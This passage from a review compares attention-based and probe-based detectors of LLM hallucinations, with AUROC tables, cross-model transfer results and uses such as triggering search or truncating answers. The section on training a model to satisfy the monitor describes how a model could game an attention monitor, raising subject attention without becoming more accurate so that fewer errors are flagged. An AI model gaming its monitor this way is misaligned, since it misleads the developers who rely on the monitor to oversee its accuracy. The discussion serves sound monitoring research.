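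Jalilifard and colleagues treat tokens as points in a network, linked by attention weights. They measure how widely tokens share attention and look for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through one. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, false answers tended to come with more diffuse attention. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the tokens of false answers attended more to themselves. So no single attention pattern indicates a false answer in every model.

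| Detector | Source | Published | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Chuang and colleagues | July 2024 | Llama 2 7B; summaries and questions with documents | 0.89–0.91 |
| Attention sinks | Binkowski and colleagues | April 2026 | Four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters; seven datasets | 0.76–0.90 |
| Attention divergence | van Dijk | May 2026 | Three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters; four datasets | 0.77–0.95 |
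| Topological signatures | Jalilifard and colleagues | September 2026 | Four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters; two datasets | 0.74–0.85 |
| LEMON | Bar-Shalom and colleagues | October 2026 | Six models absent from training; three tasks with documents | 0.65–0.76 |

These ranges can't be used to rank the detectors, because the questions, models and labels differ. Lookback Lens's figures also come from an easy version of the task, in which the researchers had marked where each false passage began and ended. It scored 0.85–0.87 on eight-token windows without those boundaries. LEMON had the hardest task because it was tested on models it had not been trained on. Its figures are averages over the three tasks for each model.

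The detectors' scores are much closer when they are tested on the same questions. Binkowski and colleagues compared their own method with Lookback Lens and five other attention-based methods. Theirs came first in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about 0.01. On trivia questions put to Llama 3.2 3B, attention sinks scored 0.84 and Lookback Lens 0.81. For the same model and dataset, van Dijk reports 0.84 for attention divergence and quotes 0.85 for a classifier on the model's internal vectors. The choice between these measures of attention seems to matter less than the model, the task and the quality of the labels.

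### Comparison with other signals

A monitor can also use the probability of the answer, agreement across repeated answers or the model's internal vectors. Using the probability takes almost no extra computation. Badu (2026) reports in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* that generating five answers took about five times as long as generating one, while a detector on internal vectors added about 1%.

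Obeso and colleagues compared these signals on Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable the model found its own words, and semantic entropy is Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much the meaning varies across samples. The linear probe reads the vector at each token in a late layer. The adapted probe also trains small additions to the model itself. These are the AUROC values:

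| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was largest in long medical answers, although the researchers had not trained them on those questions. But for short trivia answers by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. So on short questions, a developer should test simple probability measures before building anything more complicated.

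Measuring attention can also work better than comparing repeated answers. On questions that require two facts, van Dijk reports a score of 0.78 for attention divergence in Mistral 7B, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity. The comparison is only approximate because the figures for the other methods come from a different study.

None of these comparisons separates associated from unassociated errors. Obeso and colleagues' good results could come mainly from detecting invented answers about unfamiliar subjects, as SAT Probe's may have. Cheang and colleagues recommend that future tests report the two kinds of error separately.

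### Moving a detector to new topics and models

A detector that works only on the topic and model it was trained on needs new labels for each new topic or model, and high accuracy on familiar data can hide this limitation. Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on questions and tested it on summaries, then did the reverse. On the new task, it scored 0.85 and 0.82 with marked passages, but only 0.66 both times on eight-token windows. A classifier on internal vectors beat Lookback Lens on windows from its training task, scoring 0.95–0.97, but fell to 0.58–0.59 on the new task.

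Training on short questions takes less labeling because each has only one answer. But Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. SAT Probe's results on short prompts are therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on paragraphs.

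Moving a monitor to another model is harder still, because heads with the same number do different jobs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one false token, the correlation between the ratios of same-numbered heads was 0.04. Chuang and colleagues had tried learning to convert Llama 2 13B ratios into Llama 2 7B ratios. On questions with marked passages, the 7B detector then scored 0.81 on the 13B model, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained on the 13B model.

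LEMON is designed to give the same score if the heads within a layer are reordered, and to avoid relying on a layer's exact number. It represents the text as a network of tokens linked by attention and also uses each token's probability. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probability alone. Lookback Lens and classifiers on internal vectors scored 0.51–0.52, barely better than guessing.

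LEMON was trained only on answers based on documents, but it also worked on questions that models had to answer from memory. Across ten tests with other models, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probability. However, each test had at most 100 answers, and token probability did better for Phi-4-mini. LEMON's main advantage is that it needs no labels from the new model. With ten labelled examples, a version of LEMON adapted to the new model was slightly better than Lookback Lens trained on the same examples, and with more examples the two were about equal.

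Probes on internal vectors can sometimes be used with another model, despite the poor result for these vectors. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied one classifier to vectors from different models, whose numbers have no shared meaning. Obeso and colleagues instead passed one model's finished text through a second model that already had a probe. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the probe achieved on its own model's text. This approach would work even with a commercial model that returns only text. It requires an extra run of the second model, and it works less well when the model that wrote the text is larger, perhaps because the second model lacks the information needed to identify a true statement.

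### What subject attention would add

In Cheang and colleagues' tests, a probe on the vector at the last position did at least as well as subject attention on both kinds of error. This is unsurprising, because that vector includes both what the heads take from the subject and what the MLPs contribute. Subject attention can also show where a contribution came from, but that may not improve the prediction much.

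Attention as a whole seems to improve detection when added to token probabilities, as subject attention often did in the tests of SAT Probe. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested detectors on unseen models, one given only token probabilities scored 0.65, LEMON without probabilities scored 0.66, and LEMON with both attention and probabilities scored 0.69. These experiments don't show whether subject attention would still help a detector that already used both probabilities and internal vectors.

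A direct test would train two detectors on the same answers, one with subject attention and one without, and compare them on associated errors about equally well-known people. Until someone runs this test, a probe on internal vectors is the better choice for a monitor that only needs to predict errors. Subject attention is more useful for diagnosis, since it can show which part of a question the model may have neglected.

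A monitor can also use attention divergence before the model answers, but it is less accurate at that stage. On trivia questions, Van Dijk found an AUROC of 0.77 from the prompt alone and 0.87 from the answer. A system could use the first score to decide whether to search before answering, then use the second to check the answer.

### Training a model to satisfy the monitor

If a developer rewarded a model whenever a monitor based on subject attention found nothing suspicious, the model could earn the reward without becoming more accurate. It could increase the attention weight on the subject's name while moving little useful content from it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed in simpler networks that training can change attention weights while keeping the predictions nearly the same. The model could also learn to prefer answers with a strong link to the subject, whether or not they are true.

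In the example with 100 answers, suppose training turned half of the unassociated errors into associated ones. The model would make as many errors as before, but the monitor would flag 30 answers instead of 40. The share of wrong answers among those that passed would rise from 26% to 37%. A developer who watched only the number of flags would mistake this for an improvement.

This risk is hypothetical, and training against an internal signal can work. Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false statements, using probes to judge the corrections. During training, the probes read the internal vectors of the original model, which stayed fixed, so the model being trained could not earn a reward by altering those vectors. It could still have learned to write text that the original model misjudged.

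Together with the monitoring probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing its answer. Most of the benefit therefore depended on keeping the monitor running. The experiment used probes for false statements, so it doesn't show that rewarding attention to the subject would be safe. A developer who tried that should measure accuracy with a separate fact-check and keep a second detector out of the training.

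### Uses that the evidence supports

The best use for such a monitor is to decide when to search. A false alarm then causes only an unnecessary search, and when the model is wrong, the search can correct the error as well as reveal it. Suppose a search produces the right answer 90% of the time. In the example about well-known people, searching for the 40 flagged questions would raise the number of correct answers from 52 to about 80. Searching for all 100 would raise it to 90 but take two and a half times as many searches. Whether the monitor is worthwhile depends on the price of a search. Where errors are dangerous, checking every answer makes more sense. Cheang and colleagues also recommend combining internal signals with retrieval or fact-checking.

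False alarms do more harm when the monitor makes the model abstain, because each one withholds a correct answer. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for ordinary use.

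Stopping an answer partway can preserve more of it than withholding it entirely. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used LEMON to stop Llama 2 13B when an error seemed likely, and kept the text before that point. On questions with documents, users would have received 90% of the text on average, and the share of hallucinated content fell by more than 43%. The model finished 73% of its answers. This was one of LEMON's better cases, but LEMON gave a better trade-off than token probability in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

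A detector can also choose between drafts. Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one that Lookback Lens rated best. This raised the share of accurate news summaries from 49% to 59%. The source article was in the prompt, so attention to it was a sensible guide to accuracy. For a question about Obama's birthplace, choosing the draft with the most attention to his name could just as easily select the wrong answer, "Chicago".
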